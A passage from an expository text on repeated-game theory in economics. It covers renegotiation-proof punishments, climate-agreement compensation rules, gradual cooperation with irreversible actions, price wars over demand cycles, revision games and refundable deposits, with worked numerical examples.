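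The second partner can secure a share of 1.5 by responding differently to small and large cuts. If the first partner offers at least 0.75 but less than 1.5, the second accepts and neither invests again. If the first offers less than 0.75, the second refuses, both lose that period's investment, and they return to a share of 1.5 in the next period. The threat of ending the relationship is enough to deter a modest cut, because the first partner gains little from such a cut. The threat of refusal deters a large cut, and it is credible because the second partner gives up only a small offer to get a future worth 0.5 per period after costs.

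Mailath and colleagues acknowledge that the pattern looks counterintuitive. The partnership survives an insulting offer and breaks up after a slightly stingy one.

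## Whether players would carry out the punishment

Subgame perfection rules out threats that one player would abandon unilaterally, but not threats that the players would abandon together. Suppose one player in the running example cheats. Grim trigger then requires both to choose 0 forever. Neither gains by contributing alone, but both would gain by agreeing to return to $c = 1$. If players expect such an agreement, the threat no longer deters cheating.

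Ray (2006), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, illustrates the problem with a game that two players play twice. They get 4 each if both choose A, 3 each if both choose B and 1 each if both choose C. Both B and C are Nash equilibria, but A is not, because a player can get 5 by switching to B. If the players don't discount much, they can sustain A in the first round by agreeing to play B in the second, or C if anyone cheats. A player who cheats then gains 1 in the first round and loses 2 in the second. But once the first round is over, both prefer B to C whatever has happened. If they can talk again then, they will choose B, so nothing deters cheating in the first round and they can't sustain A.

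The duopoly's stick-and-carrot punishment has the same weakness.

### A test for punishments

Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, call a subgame-perfect equilibrium *weakly renegotiation-proof* if there are no two histories such that both players prefer the play it prescribes after one to the play it prescribes after the other. Players who believe that cooperation would work before anyone has cheated seem to have little reason to think it impossible afterwards. Bernheim and Ray independently proposed the same definition in 1989. Grim trigger fails this test in the running example because it gives each player a value of 0.5 after some histories and 0 after others. An equilibrium whose punishment hurts the deviator and benefits the victim can pass.

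Farrell and Maskin give a test for which payoffs survive. A pair of payoffs $(v_1, v_2)$ above the minmax level is weakly renegotiation-proof for sufficiently patient players if, for each player $i$, there is a pair of actions $a^i$ such that

$$\max_{a_i} u_i(a_i, a^i_j) < v_i \quad\text{and}\quad u_j(a^i) \ge v_j,$$

where $j$ is the other player. The first condition means that the actions used to punish $i$ leave $i$ worse off than the plan does, even if $i$ responds as well as possible. The second means that $j$ does at least as well during the punishment as under the plan, and so has no reason to call it off. The players use $a^i$ for some number of periods and then return to the plan. If $i$ fails to cooperate in the punishment, it starts again. Farrell and Maskin call for such actions at every discount factor, not only for patient players, though the first inequality can then hold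 with equality.

Günther (2017), in *A Note on “Renegotiation in Repeated Games”*, found a mistake in how the proof handles payoffs that players can reach only by varying their actions over time. In the published version of the note, Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon (2019) repair the proof under slightly stronger conditions. The mistake doesn't affect payoffs that a single pair of actions produces, including the payoffs from every constant plan in the running example and the duopoly.

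### Penance in the running example

The one-sided punishment in the running example benefits the victim, who contributes nothing for one period while the deviator contributes. Economists call this kind of punishment *penance*.

At $\delta = 1/2$, a penance of $c = 1$ deters cheating as well as grim trigger does. The victim earns 1 during the penance and would earn only 0.5 by forgiving, so the deviator has nothing to offer that would persuade the victim to forgive.

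Players with $\delta$ below 1/2 can use the same punishment at a lower level of effort. Suppose the plan is $c$ and the penance is one period in which the deviator contributes $c$ and the victim nothing. Cheating on either the plan or the penance saves $c^2/2$ today. It costs $c$ one period later, when the player contributes but receives nothing. Neither pays if

$$\frac{c^2}{2} \le \delta c, \quad\text{or}\quad c \le 2\delta.$$

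This is the same limit as under grim trigger. The victim receives $c$ during the penance instead of $c - c^2/2$, and so prefers the penance to forgiveness at every level of effort. Requiring weak renegotiation-proofness therefore does not reduce the effort players can sustain at any discount factor.

### Which payoffs survive in other games

The prisoner's dilemma works the same way. In Farrell and Maskin's version, two cooperators earn 2 each, two defectors earn 0, and a lone defector earns 3 while the cooperator loses 1. If the deviator cooperates for one period while the victim defects, the deviator earns 3 less than under mutual cooperation. Cheating gains 1, so this punishment deters it when $\delta \ge 1/3$, the same threshold as grim trigger. Farrell and Maskin credit van Damme with showing that renegotiation does not change the range of discount factors that support mutual cooperation.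 They consider the prisoner's dilemma unusual because its players can hold a deviator to the minmax payoff while the victim earns more than under any acceptable agreement.

In the duopoly, a firm cannot hold its rival to the minmax payoff and still profit from the punishment. The firms can punish firm 1 by having it produce nothing while firm 2 produces $q$. If firm 1 breaks the agreement, its best reply earns $(1-q)^2/4$, so a higher $q$ makes the punishment harsher. But firm 2 earns $q(1-q)$, which falls as $q$ rises above 1/2. Holding firm 1 to its minmax payoff of zero requires $q=1$, which leaves firm 2 with nothing.

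Weak renegotiation-proofness mainly rules out very unequal agreements. Farrell and Maskin find that when firms divide the maximum joint profit, each must receive more than a ninth of it for the agreement to be weakly renegotiation-proof, whereas the folk theorem allows any positive share. Measured by area, about 88% of the payoff pairs above the minmax level meet the condition.

The equal split survives at moderate discount factors too. Suppose that after a deviation from the joint optimum, the offender produces nothing for one period and the other firm produces 2/3. Cheating on the plan gains 1/64 and costs 1/8 in the next period, so it doesn't pay if $\delta \ge 1/8$. The offender could earn 1/36 by producing during its penance, but it would then have to shut down for another period, at a cost of 1/8. The other firm earns 2/9 and could earn 1/4 by cutting its output to 1/2. That also gains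 1/36, and the firm would then have to do penance itself. Neither temptation pays if

$$\frac{1}{36} \le \frac{\delta}{8}, \quad\text{or}\quad \delta \ge \frac29.$$

The other firm earns 2/9 during the punishment, more than the 1/8 it earns under the plan, so it has no wish to forgive. Unlike Nash reversion, this punishment survives renegotiation, and it requires a discount factor of only about 0.22, less than half the 9/17 required under Nash reversion. If firms have no production costs, a symmetric price war followed by a return to the joint optimum can sustain cooperation at discount factors as low as 1/8, but both firms would want to abandon the price war.

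Collusion is harder to sustain when firms selling identical goods compete on price. If the victim charges a non-random price and makes a profit during the punishment, the offender can undercut it slightly and take that profit, so the punishment hardly hurts the offender. Farrell and Maskin show that no profitable agreement survives if firms use only non-random prices.

The victim can do better by choosing its price at random, so that the offender does not know what price to undercut. With such punishments, very patient firms can sustain any division of the maximum joint profit that gives each more than about 32%. Only about 47%, by area, of the payoff pairs above the minmax level can be sustained this way. The result assumes that firms can check afterwards whether a rival randomised with the agreed probabilities. Farrell and Maskin consider this assumption unnecessary, but Safronov and Strulovici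 (2014), in *Explicit Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, say that counterexamples exist.

*Efficient Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria* (Evans and Maskin, 1989) proves that almost every two-player game with finitely many actions has an efficient, weakly renegotiation-proof equilibrium if players are patient enough. One exception is a version of stone-paper-scissors in which both players lose when they match. Punishing one player in that game also punishes the other, and a weakly renegotiation-proof equilibrium can give only the one-period Nash payoff.

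### What counts as a credible alternative

Weak renegotiation-proofness only compares an equilibrium's continuations with one another. Playing the stage-game Nash equilibrium forever satisfies it because the continuation is the same after every history, even if both players could do much better under a different agreement. Farrell and Maskin therefore call an equilibrium *strongly renegotiation-proof* if it is weakly renegotiation-proof and, after every history, no other weakly renegotiation-proof equilibrium is better for both players.

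The penance equilibrium in the running example meets this stricter standard at $\delta = 1/2$. The plan itself is first-best, so only the penance is in doubt. It gives the victim an average value of 0.75, made up of 1 today and 0.5 in every later period. To see that no equilibrium can offer more, suppose the other player contributes $x$ today. This player must expect a later value of at least $x^2/2$, and the two players' joint value can never exceed 1. The victim's value is therefore at most

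$$\tfrac12 x + \tfrac12\left(1 - \frac{x^2}{2}\right),$$

which reaches its maximum of 0.75 at $x = 1$. The victim would veto any alternative.

For very patient duopolists, the stricter standard raises the minimum share of joint profit from a ninth to a quarter. Under price competition with identical goods, Farrell and Maskin report that no strongly renegotiation-proof equilibrium exists at high discount factors. Players could object to any candidate by proposing another, but that one would be open to objection too.

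Pearce proposed a different approach in 1987. According to Farrell and Maskin, he allows an equilibrium to include outcomes that are worse for both players than others it includes, as long as no other self-enforcing agreement could avoid outcomes that bad. Players who forgive a deviation and resume cooperation still need a threat to sustain that cooperation. If the threat is as bad as the punishment they cancelled, they cannot consistently reject the punishment and rely on the threat.

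Pearce, Abreu and Stacchetti (1989), in *Renegotiation and Symmetry in Repeated Games*, apply a related idea to symmetric games, assuming that players have equal bargaining power. A player can object to a low value if some other self-enforcing agreement gives every player a higher value after every history.

In the running example this rule is more restrictive than Farrell and Maskin's. Let $w$ be the lowest value that an equilibrium ever gives a player. Sustaining effort $c$ requires

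$$(1-\delta)\frac{c^2}{2} \le \delta\left(c - \frac{c^2}{2} - w\right), \quad\text{or}\quad w \le c - \frac{c^2}{2\delta}.$$

The right side is largest at $c = \delta$, where it equals $\delta/2$. The players can achieve this value by requiring a deviator to contribute $\delta$ for one period while the victim contributes only $\delta/2$. Anyone threatened with a value below $\delta/2$ can point to this agreement, so the players cannot sustain effort above $\delta$. They get 44% of the first-best payoff instead of 75% at $\delta = 0.25$, 75% instead of 100% at $\delta = 0.5$, and 96% at $\delta = 0.8$. Pearce likewise found that under his definition the loss from renegotiation vanishes as $\delta$ approaches 1.

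The definitions differ in what players can credibly propose after someone has cheated. Under Farrell and Maskin's definition, anything the players would do after one history is available after every other, so grim trigger at $c = 1$ fails because they could go back to $c = 1$. Under Pearce and colleagues' definition, players cannot credibly propose returning to $c = 1$, since at $\delta = 1/2$ it depends on equally severe threats, but they can propose $c = 0.5$, which needs only mild ones. Penance at $c = 1$ passes Farrell and Maskin's test but fails Pearce and colleagues' because the deviator's value during penance is 0.

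Safronov and Strulovici model the renegotiation itself. After each period, one player may get a chance to propose a new plan, which the other accepts or rejects. Suppose the players in the running example at $\delta = 1/2$ are meant to choose 0 after a deviation, and the deviator proposes returning to $c = 1$. If the strategies reward refusal with a period of penance by the proposer, the other player gets 0.75 by refusing and 0.5 by accepting. The other player therefore refuses, and a punishment that hurts both players can survive even though they are free to renegotiate.

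With finitely many actions, very patient players and frequent chances to propose, Safronov and Strulovici find that payoffs survive if each player gets more than the minmax payoff and more than they would get under the other player's favourite outcome. In the running example and the duopoly, a player gets no more than the minmax payoff under the other's favourite outcome, so the condition, applied to these games, excludes nothing that the folk theorem allows. This result depends on the assumption that players who reject a proposal can count on their reward, which requires strategies that anticipate every possible proposal.

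### Compensation in public-good games

Penance in the running example wastes effort, since the joint payoff falls from 1 to 0.5 while one player works and the other does nothing. *Self-enforcing strategies to deter free-riding in the climate change mitigation game* (Heitzig, Lessmann and Zou, 2011) studies games in which punishment need not waste anything. Each country chooses how much to cut emissions, and its benefit depends on the total cut. Countries can trade emissions permits, so the cuts are made where they cost least, and cutting one more unit costs every country the same.

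The countries first agree on targets that add up to the best total. If some fall short, their obligations for the next period follow the rule

$$\text{obligation} = \text{target} + \alpha\,(\text{own shortfall} - \text{average shortfall}).$$

The adjustments add up to zero, so the total obligation never changes. Suppose three countries benefit equally, $\delta = 0.8$ and $\alpha = 1/\delta = 1.25$. If one country falls 6 units short, the average shortfall is 2, so its obligation next period rises by 5 units and the other two countries' obligations fall by 2.5 each. If an extra unit costs 1, the offender saves at most 6 and loses 2 in benefits, a net gain of at most 4. The 5 extra units next period cost at least 5, or at least 4 in today's terms. If every country meets its new obligation, the original targets apply again in the following period.

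Heitzig and colleagues prove that no group of countries gains by deviating together from their strategy. The strategy also avoids renegotiation because the total emissions cut stays at the best level even during the punishment. The countries' joint payoff is already as high as it can be, so a new agreement that benefits one country must hurt another. By contrast, the Kyoto Protocol increased a country's later obligation by 1.3 times its shortfall without reducing anyone else's. The total then exceeds the best level, so all countries could gain by agreeing to cancel part of the added obligation.

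*Refundable Deposits* considers a milder alternative for public-good games, in which some players continue to contribute after a deviation. This limits the damage to everyone, but the deviator still benefits from those contributions, so the more the others contribute, the more tempting it is to deviate. Under Heitzig and colleagues' rule, the deviator has to contribute more so that the others can contribute less.

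Players' willingness to carry out the punishment depends heavily on permit trading. In the running example, the same rule with $\alpha = 1$ would require a player who had contributed 0 instead of 1 to contribute 1.5 next time, while the other contributes 0.5. The total is still 2, but the combined cost rises from 1 to 1.25 because the marginal cost of effort is increasing. The joint payoff falls from 1 to 0.75, so the players could share a gain by agreeing on something else.

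Heitzig and colleagues also set no upper limit on contributions. Less patient countries can then use a larger $\alpha$, and a country that keeps falling short faces ever larger obligations while the others contribute less and less. If contributions and losses have limits, whether the rule deters large shortfalls again depends on $\delta$ and on the costs and benefits of cutting emissions.

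## Plans that must change over time

The best symmetric plan is constant because the players face the same decision in every period. In many relationships, the decision changes over time. Weapons are hard to rebuild once a country has destroyed them, a cartel's market grows and shrinks, and some partnerships have a fixed end date. The players then do better if they vary how much they cooperate, and sometimes a constant plan gets them nothing.

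### Cooperation that players cannot take back

Lockwood and Thomas (2002), in *Gradualism and Irreversibility*, study two players who can raise their level of cooperation but never lower it. Examples include disarmament, scrapping fishing boats, and installing cleaner technology that would be expensive to replace. Neither player can cheat by cutting back, but neither can retaliate that way either, so the only threat left is to stop increasing cooperation.

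Suppose that under the plan both players choose $c_t$ in period $t$, starting from $c_0 = 0$. Write $\pi(a, b)$ for the payoff of a player who chooses $a$ while the other chooses $b$. Since effort is costly, the best deviation in period $t$ is to stay at $c_{t-1}$. By the time the other player notices, that player has already moved up to $c_t$ and must stay there. From then on neither raises effort again. This threat is credible, because nobody wants to do more for a partner who will never respond. It is also the harshest threat available, because the other player cannot go below $c_t$. The deviator therefore earns $\pi(c_{t-1}, c_t)$ in every period, and the plan is an equilibrium if

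$$\pi(c_{t-1}, c_t) \le (1-\delta)\sum_{\tau=t}^{\infty}\delta^{\tau-t}\,\pi(c_\tau, c_\tau) \quad\text{for every } t \ge 1.$$

Under the best plan, both sides are equal in every period. If there were room to spare in some period, the players could raise their effort slightly in that period. This would increase their payoffs, give them more reason to comply earlier and make the next step up cheaper. Combining the equations for two successive periods gives

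$$\pi(c_{t-1}, c_t) - \pi(c_t, c_t) = \delta\,[\pi(c_t, c_{t+1}) - \pi(c_t, c_t)].$$

The left side is the payoff a player loses each period by taking a step, and the right side is the discounted benefit of the other player's next step. Later steps drop out because the player will be indifferent between continuing and stopping in the next period, so the gains from those steps exactly equal the losses.

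In the running example the equation becomes $(c_t^2 - c_{t-1}^2)/2 = \delta(c_{t+1} - c_t)$. Adding up the steps from the start gives a simple rule:

$$c_{t+1} = c_1 + \frac{c_t^2}{2\delta}.$$

If $c_1$ is above $\delta/2$, this sequence grows without limit and exceeds the first-best, which no equilibrium path can do. If $c_1$ is $\delta/2$ or less, the sequence converges. The best plan starts at the highest possible value, $\delta/2$, and converges to $\delta$. At $\delta = 0.8$, the players choose 0.4, 0.5, 0.556 and 0.593 in the first four periods, 0.689 in the tenth and about 0.785 in the hundredth. They approach 0.8 but never reach it. With reversible actions, the same players could choose 1 immediately.

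The path can never reach its limit. If it did, the last step up would lower each player's own payoff in every later period and bring no further step in return, so both players would refuse to take it. Cooperation that rises at all must therefore keep rising forever, by smaller and smaller amounts.

The limit is below the first-best because the steps become harder to sustain as effort rises. In the running example, the ratio of one step to the previous one is the average of the last two efforts divided by $\delta$. Once effort exceeds $\delta$, each step has to be larger than the one before, so the path can no longer converge. Lockwood and Thomas prove a general version for smooth payoffs. Let $\gamma(c)$ be the cost of a small increase in a player's own effort divided by the benefit of an equal increase by the other player. If the best path has a positive limit, then $\gamma = \delta$ there.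 At the first-best, marginal cost equals marginal benefit, so $\gamma = 1$. Since $\delta$ is below 1, the path always stops short of the first-best.

Because the constraint holds with equality in the first period, the average value of the best plan is $\pi(0, c_1)$. In the running example this is $\delta/2$, which is a fraction $\delta$ of the first-best payoff.

| $\delta$ | First effort | Limit | Payoff, irreversible actions | Payoff, reversible actions |
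|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 25% | 75% |
| 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.50 | 50% | 100% |
| 0.80 | 0.400 | 0.80 | 80% | 100% |
| 0.95 | 0.475 | 0.95 | 95% | 100% |

Here, the harm from weakening players' threats outweighs the benefit of preventing them from backsliding. The difference disappears as $\delta$ approaches 1, when both the limit and the payoff approach the first-best.

Lockwood and Thomas find a different pattern in what they call the linear kinked case. Suppose each unit of effort costs its provider $k$ and gives the other player 1, with $k$ below 1, until both players reach the first-best level $c^*$. Beyond that point more effort brings no benefit. Each step is now $k/\delta$ times the previous one at every level of effort. If $\delta \le k$, the steps can't shrink and no cooperation is possible. If $\delta > k$, the best path is

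$$c_t = \left[1 - \left(\frac{k}{\delta}\right)^t\right]c^*,$$

which converges to the first-best itself. With $k = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.8$, the players are at 37.5% of the first-best level in the first period, 61% in the second and 85% in the fourth. Their payoff is 75% of the first-best payoff. If they could reverse their actions, they could start at $c^*$ whenever $\delta \ge k$. So in the linear case irreversibility slows cooperation down but hardly changes how patient the players must be.

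The linear case also covers gradual payments towards a shared project, which Marx and Matthews modelled in 1998. Paying 1 once is equivalent to paying $1-\delta$ in every period forever, so a one-time contribution is like a permanent increase in effort. Suppose each unit contributed is eventually worth 0.6 to each of two people. Neither would pay alone, since a unit costs 1, but both gain if they pay together. At $\delta = 0.8$, each can pay a sixth of their share immediately and then five sixths of the previous instalment in each later period. If $\delta$ is 2/3 or less, nobody contributes anything.

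Patience does not always bring the players close to the first-best. Suppose effort costs 0.5 per unit, and the other player's benefit equals the effort received until effort reaches 1, where the benefit jumps to 2. A bridge is similar, since most of its value comes with the last section. The first-best gives each player 1.5, but the path never reaches 1, so very patient players average about 0.5.

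A little reversibility helps sustain cooperation. If players can cut their effort by a small fixed percentage each period, cheating becomes more profitable, but retaliation also becomes harsher. Lockwood and Thomas report that the harsher retaliation has the larger effect when the percentage is small. With any positive degree of reversibility, players who are patient enough can go straight to the first-best.

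Cooperation can be gradual even when actions are reversible. Governments can raise tariffs again after cutting them, yet they have negotiated tariff cuts in many small rounds. Lockwood and Thomas point to explanations other than irreversibility. In one, by Staiger, workers who leave a protected industry may lose their specialised skills, so the government gains less from restoring the tariff and the next cut is easier to sustain.

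### Stakes that rise and fall

Even if players can reverse their actions freely, a constant plan may not be best when the temptation to cheat varies. Rotemberg and Saloner (1984), in *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Business Cycles and Price Wars During Booms*, study a cartel that faces random demand. The firms see current demand before they act, and demand is independent across periods. A boom therefore raises the profit from cheating today but does not change what firms expect to lose later.

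Suppose that both players' payoffs in the running example are multiplied by a stake $\theta$, which is 0.5 or 1.5 with equal chance in each period. Let $V$ be the average value of cooperation before the next stake is known. Under grim trigger a deviator gets 0 in the future, so the constraint is

$$(1-\delta)\,\theta\,\frac{c^2}{2} \le \delta V.$$

At $\delta = 1/2$ this simplifies to $\theta c^2/2 \le V$. If the players always chose $c = 1$, $V$ would be 0.5. That is enough to deter cheating in low periods, which gains 0.25, but not in high periods, which gains 0.75. The players therefore have to lower their effort in high periods to some $c_H$. The value of the relationship is then

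$$V = \tfrac12\cdot 0.5\cdot\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\cdot 1.5\left(c_H - \frac{c_H^2}{2}\right) = \frac18 + \frac34\left(c_H - \frac{c_H^2}{2}\right).$$

The highest sustainable $c_H$ makes the gain from cheating, $\tfrac34 c_H^2$, equal to $V$. This gives $9c_H^2 - 6c_H - 1 = 0$, and so

$$c_H = \frac{1+\sqrt2}{3} \approx 0.80.$$

With this plan, $V$ is about 0.486, or 97% of the first-best payoff. The players cooperate less in high periods than in low ones, but they still earn more.

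Being able to adjust effort matters here because players who could choose only 0 or 1 would get nothing at $\delta = 1/2$. They couldn't sustain 1 when the stakes are high, and cooperating only when the stakes are low would be worth 0.125, too little to deter a gain of 0.25 from deviating. They would need a $\delta$ of at least 0.6.

The effect is stronger when firms compete on price. Suppose two firms sell identical goods at no cost, and demand is $\theta(1-p)$ with the same two values of $\theta$. A firm can double its current profit by slightly undercutting its rival. The future losses from doing so don't depend on today's demand, so the profit that firms can sustain has the same cap in every period. When monopoly profit exceeds this cap, the firms must lower their price. At $\delta = 0.55$, they can charge the monopoly price of 0.5 in low periods but only about 0.155 in high periods.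 If demand never changed, they could charge 0.5 in every period.

When firms choose quantities, whether a boom makes cheating more tempting depends on the shape of demand. With linear demand and costs, the gain from cheating on the joint optimum always rises in a boom. Rotemberg and Saloner compute an example in which the cartel's price rises with demand but, past a certain point, lies further and further below the monopoly price. They also construct a case in which a boom makes cheating less tempting.

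Rotemberg and Saloner's theory contradicted economists' usual view that price wars break out in recessions. In annual data for 1947–1981, they found that when the American economy grew one percentage point faster, the real price of cement grew about 0.4 to 0.9 points more slowly. They also cite Bresnahan's study of American carmakers, which found competitive pricing in 1955, a boom year, and collusive pricing in 1954 and 1956, when the economy was weak. The car evidence rests on a single boom, and they acknowledge that their cement regressions leave out other influences on price, such as production capacity.

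The theory also depends on demand being unpredictable, but in actual business cycles, firms in a boom may expect a downturn. *The Impact of Cyclical Demand Movements on Collusive Behavior* allows expectations to change over the cycle and finds that the gain from cheating is still greatest in booms, but collusion is hardest in recessions, when a price war would destroy less profit.

In the running example, the effort players can sustain today depends on how they expect the stakes to change. Suppose the stakes are multiplied by $g$ each period. The payoff from a given effort next period is then worth $\delta g$ times the payoff from the same effort today, so the highest sustainable effort changes from $2\delta$ to $2\delta g$. At $\delta = 1/2$, players whose stakes grow by 10% a period can sustain $c = 1$, while players whose stakes shrink by 10% can sustain only 0.9, even in a period when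 both pairs have the same stakes.

### A known last period

If the stage game has only one Nash equilibrium and the stakes fall to zero on a date that everybody knows, cooperation unravels backward from the last period. The retaliation loss is then zero in every period, so the incentive constraint allows no deviation gain. In the running example, effort is 0 in every period, however long the game lasts. If the stage game has several Nash equilibria, cooperation can survive, because the players can make the equilibrium they play in the last period depend on earlier actions.

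Milchtaich and Weiss (2002), in *Acquired Cooperation in Finite-Horizon Games*, obtain the same kind of link by letting cooperation change players' preferences. In one version, players become less selfish as long as everyone cooperates, and become completely selfish again as soon as anyone defects. Suppose that each player in the running example puts weight $w$ on their own payoff and $1-w$ on the average of the two payoffs. Their preferred effort in the last period is then $(1-w)/(1+w)$. If $w$ starts at 1 and halves after each period of cooperation, this effort is 0.6 in a three-period game and 0.88 in a five-period game. After any defection it is 0. The players therefore have something to lose in the last period, so they can sustain some cooperation before it.

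Cooperation may still fail in the middle of the game. Early on, a defector loses many periods of cooperation, and near the end, defecting has little appeal. Halfway through, the players may have too little left to lose and still be too selfish to cooperate for its own sake. If they expect to defect then, the earlier cooperation unravels as well. Milchtaich and Weiss rule this out by requiring that the gain from being the first to stop in any period not exceed a certain weighted average of the gains from stopping one period earlier and one period later. It is then enough to check the first and last periods.

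### Revising an action before a deadline

The unravelling argument also requires a last period that players can identify when they reach it. A revision game has a known deadline but no known last move, because the players revise their prepared actions at random moments and only the actions in place at the deadline count. In *Revision Games*, Kamada and Kandori (2020) let these moments arrive at rate $\lambda$. Traders who can change their orders until a stock market opens are in a similar position. The risk of retaliation shrinks to zero as the deadline approaches, so the plan has to change over time.

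Let $x(t)$ be the action that both players prepare if they can revise when time $t$ remains. After a deviation, both revert to the Nash action. A deviation made with time $t$ left pays off only if no other opportunity arrives, which has probability $e^{-\lambda t}$. If others do arrive, the last of them comes with about $s$ left with probability density $\lambda e^{-\lambda s}$, and the deviator then gets the Nash payoff $\pi^N$ instead of $\pi(x(s))$. The incentive constraint is therefore

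$$G(x(t))\,e^{-\lambda t} \le \int_0^t [\pi(x(s)) - \pi^N]\,\lambda e^{-\lambda s}\,ds.$$

Under the best plan this holds with equality until the action reaches the first-best. Differentiating both sides with respect to $t$ and dividing by $e^{-\lambda t}$ gives

$$G'(x)\,\frac{dx}{dt} = \lambda\,[G(x) + \pi(x) - \pi^N].$$

In the running example $G(x) = x^2/2$ and $\pi(x) = x - x^2/2$, so the right side is $\lambda x$. The left side is $x\,dx/dt$. Dividing by $x$ leaves $dx/dt = \lambda$, and since effort must be 0 at the deadline,

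$$x(t) = \min(1, \lambda t).$$

If opportunities to revise arrive once an hour on average, the players prepare full effort until one hour before the deadline. They would revise to 0.5 if an opportunity came with half an hour left, and to 0.1 if one came with six minutes left.

The constraint also explains why this plan earns 74% of the first-best payoff. With time $1/\lambda$ left, the chance that no further opportunity arrives is $1/e$, and in that case each player earns 0.5. By the constraint, the payoffs from all later revisions add $G(1)/e$, or $0.5/e$. The total is $1/e$, or about 0.37 out of a possible 0.5. This share doesn't depend on $\lambda$, because more frequent opportunities only move the final phase closer to the deadline.

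In the duopoly, the same equation gives a plan in which each firm prepares the joint optimum of 1/4 until about $1.09/\lambda$ before the deadline, then raises output towards the Nash level of 1/3. An earlier version, Kamada and Kandori (2018), *Revision Games Part I*, reports that firms choosing quantities can reach 97% of the fully collusive payoff. That figure makes cooperation look easier than it is, because the Nash equilibrium already gives the firms 89%. The firms obtain about 71% of the possible gain over the Nash profit, close to the 74% in the running example.

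When firms compete on price for buyers spread along a line, they cut their prices as the deadline approaches. How much they earn depends on how different their goods are, which is represented by the travel cost $\tau$. Kamada and Kandori find that if buyers value the good at 10 and $\tau$ is 5, firms obtain 89% of the possible gain over the Nash profit and start cutting prices only about $0.24/\lambda$ before the deadline. If $\tau$ is 1, they obtain 36% and start cutting about $1.65/\lambda$ before the deadline.

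The decline comes from the fixed deadline. Kamada and Kandori also consider a version without one, in which two samurai must defend a village against bandits who will attack only once. Each night the attack comes with probability $p$, and each samurai sees whether the other has turned up. The game is equivalent to a repeated game with discount factor $\delta(1-p)$, because every night looks the same. Players in the running example could sustain a constant effort of up to $2\delta(1-p)$, even though they would receive a payoff only once.

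### Forgiving mistakes before the deadline

Permanent retaliation is costly in a revision game if players sometimes prepare the wrong action by accident. Hao, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *Cooperation, Retaliation and Forgiveness in Revision Games*, propose a limited version. If somebody deviates with time $t$ left, both players use the Nash action for the next $kt$ units of time, where $k$ is a fraction between 0 and 1, and then return to the plan. The constraint becomes

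$$G(x(t))\,e^{-\lambda t} \le \int_{(1-k)t}^{t}[\pi(x(s)) - \pi^N]\,\lambda e^{-\lambda s}\,ds.$$

With a smaller $k$, retaliation ends sooner, so the players must plan to cooperate less. In the running example, when $t$ is very small just before the deadline, a plan of the form $x(t) = m\lambda t$ satisfies the constraint if $m$ is no larger than about $k(2-k)$. Permanent retaliation ($k = 1$) gives the $\lambda t$ derived above. If retaliation lasts a third of the remaining time ($k = 1/3$), the players can sustain only about 5/9 of that effort.

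Hao and colleagues use plans that hold the action constant for stretches of time, each shorter than the one before. They show that the best such plan never moves away from the Nash action as the deadline approaches. Because the action stays constant in the final stretch, a player can still gain by cheating moments before the deadline, and will almost certainly escape retaliation. The plan is therefore only an approximate equilibrium there, unless the players switch to a continuously falling plan at the end.

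They then simulated players who make mistakes at 2%, 10% or 30% of their revision opportunities, in a game whose payoffs are twice those of the running example. Limited retaliation did better than grim trigger, and its advantage grew with the error rate. Among retaliation fractions of 0.33, 0.6 and 0.85, the mildest did best at every error rate.

Grim trigger did especially badly in long games, which give players more chances to make a mistake. If there are 50 opportunities on average and each player errs 2% of the time, the chance that neither ever errs is only about 14%. After a mistake, both players are likely to end up at the Nash action under grim trigger, while under limited retaliation they usually have time to recover.

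These simulations compare payoffs when players follow the strategies, but Hao and colleagues derive the incentive constraint for players who make no mistakes. When errors are frequent, a player gains less from complying because retaliation may come anyway. So the results show that forgiveness limits the damage from errors, but not that the simulated strategies remain equilibria when errors are common. Without errors, grim trigger is better because its threat is stronger.

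### Deposits returned at the end

In an ordinary game with a known last period, players can also give themselves something to lose later by setting money aside. *Refundable Deposits* adds a neutral intermediary, to whom each player may pay a deposit after each period's payoffs. The intermediary returns the money after the last period, except to the first player who deviated from the plan or skipped a deposit. After any deviation, the players also switch to a Nash equilibrium for the rest of the game.

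Three periods are enough in the running example at $\delta = 0.8$. Suppose both players choose $c = 1$ in every period, and each pays a deposit of 0.2 after the first period and 0.3 after the second. The intermediary returns 0.5 to each player at the end. We can check every decision by working backward.

- In the third period a player gets 0.5 from cooperating and 0.5 from the refund. Cheating yields 1 and no refund, so the player is indifferent.
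- In the second period, cooperating yields 0.5, less the deposit of 0.3, plus $0.8 \times 1$ from the third period. This is also exactly 1, which is what cheating yields.
- In the first period, cooperating yields $0.5 - 0.2 + 0.8 \times 1 = 1.1$, more than the 1 from cheating.

Paying each deposit is also worthwhile, because skipping one saves at most 0.3 and ends cooperation. Without deposits, the players would earn nothing. With them, each player has a total discounted payoff of 1.1, compared with 1.22 if they could cooperate without deposits. The payoff is 0.12 lower because money returned later is worth less to them.

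*Refundable Deposits* proves that, under any deposit scheme, the stake cannot be smaller than the temptation in the last period, which here is 0.5. Collecting the stake as late as the incentive constraints allow costs the least. If both players instead paid the whole 0.5 after the first period, the cost would rise from 0.12 to 0.18. Earlier proposals for climate agreements collected a single deposit before the start, which costs even more when players discount the future.

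Deposits do not make impatient players cooperate. In the first period the players have not yet paid anything, so cooperation must be worth more than cheating before the deposits can help. In the running example with $c = 1$, this means

$$\tfrac12(1 + \delta + \dots + \delta^{T-1}) > 1,$$

where $T$ is the number of periods, with some room left for the cost of the deposits. At $\delta = 0.8$, two periods give only 0.9 and three give 1.22. At $\delta = 1/2$ or below, no number of periods is enough. The endless game has almost the same limit, because grim trigger sustains $c = 1$ only if $\delta \ge 1/2$. Less patient players can use deposits to support a lower level of effort, just as they would in the endless game.

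The main theorem in *Refundable Deposits* extends this to other games with finitely many actions. If Nash reversion sustains a plan in the infinitely repeated game with some margin, deposits can sustain the same actions in every period of a long enough finite game. The proof uses the same small deposit $d$ in each period. Over $T$ periods the stake grows to $Td$, while the total discounted cost never exceeds $d/(1-\delta)$, so players in a long game can build a large stake at little cost. In most of the standard prisoner's dilemmas that the paper examines, two or three periods are enough if the players choose the deposits well.

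The intermediary has to see what the players do, announce the refund rule in advance and keep to it. It needs no money of its own, and the players pay in voluntarily. But an institution that can observe cheating and withhold money performs part of a court's role. The players avoid unravelling because somebody outside the game can make a binding promise about what happens after the last period.

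## Players who differ in patience, and payments between them

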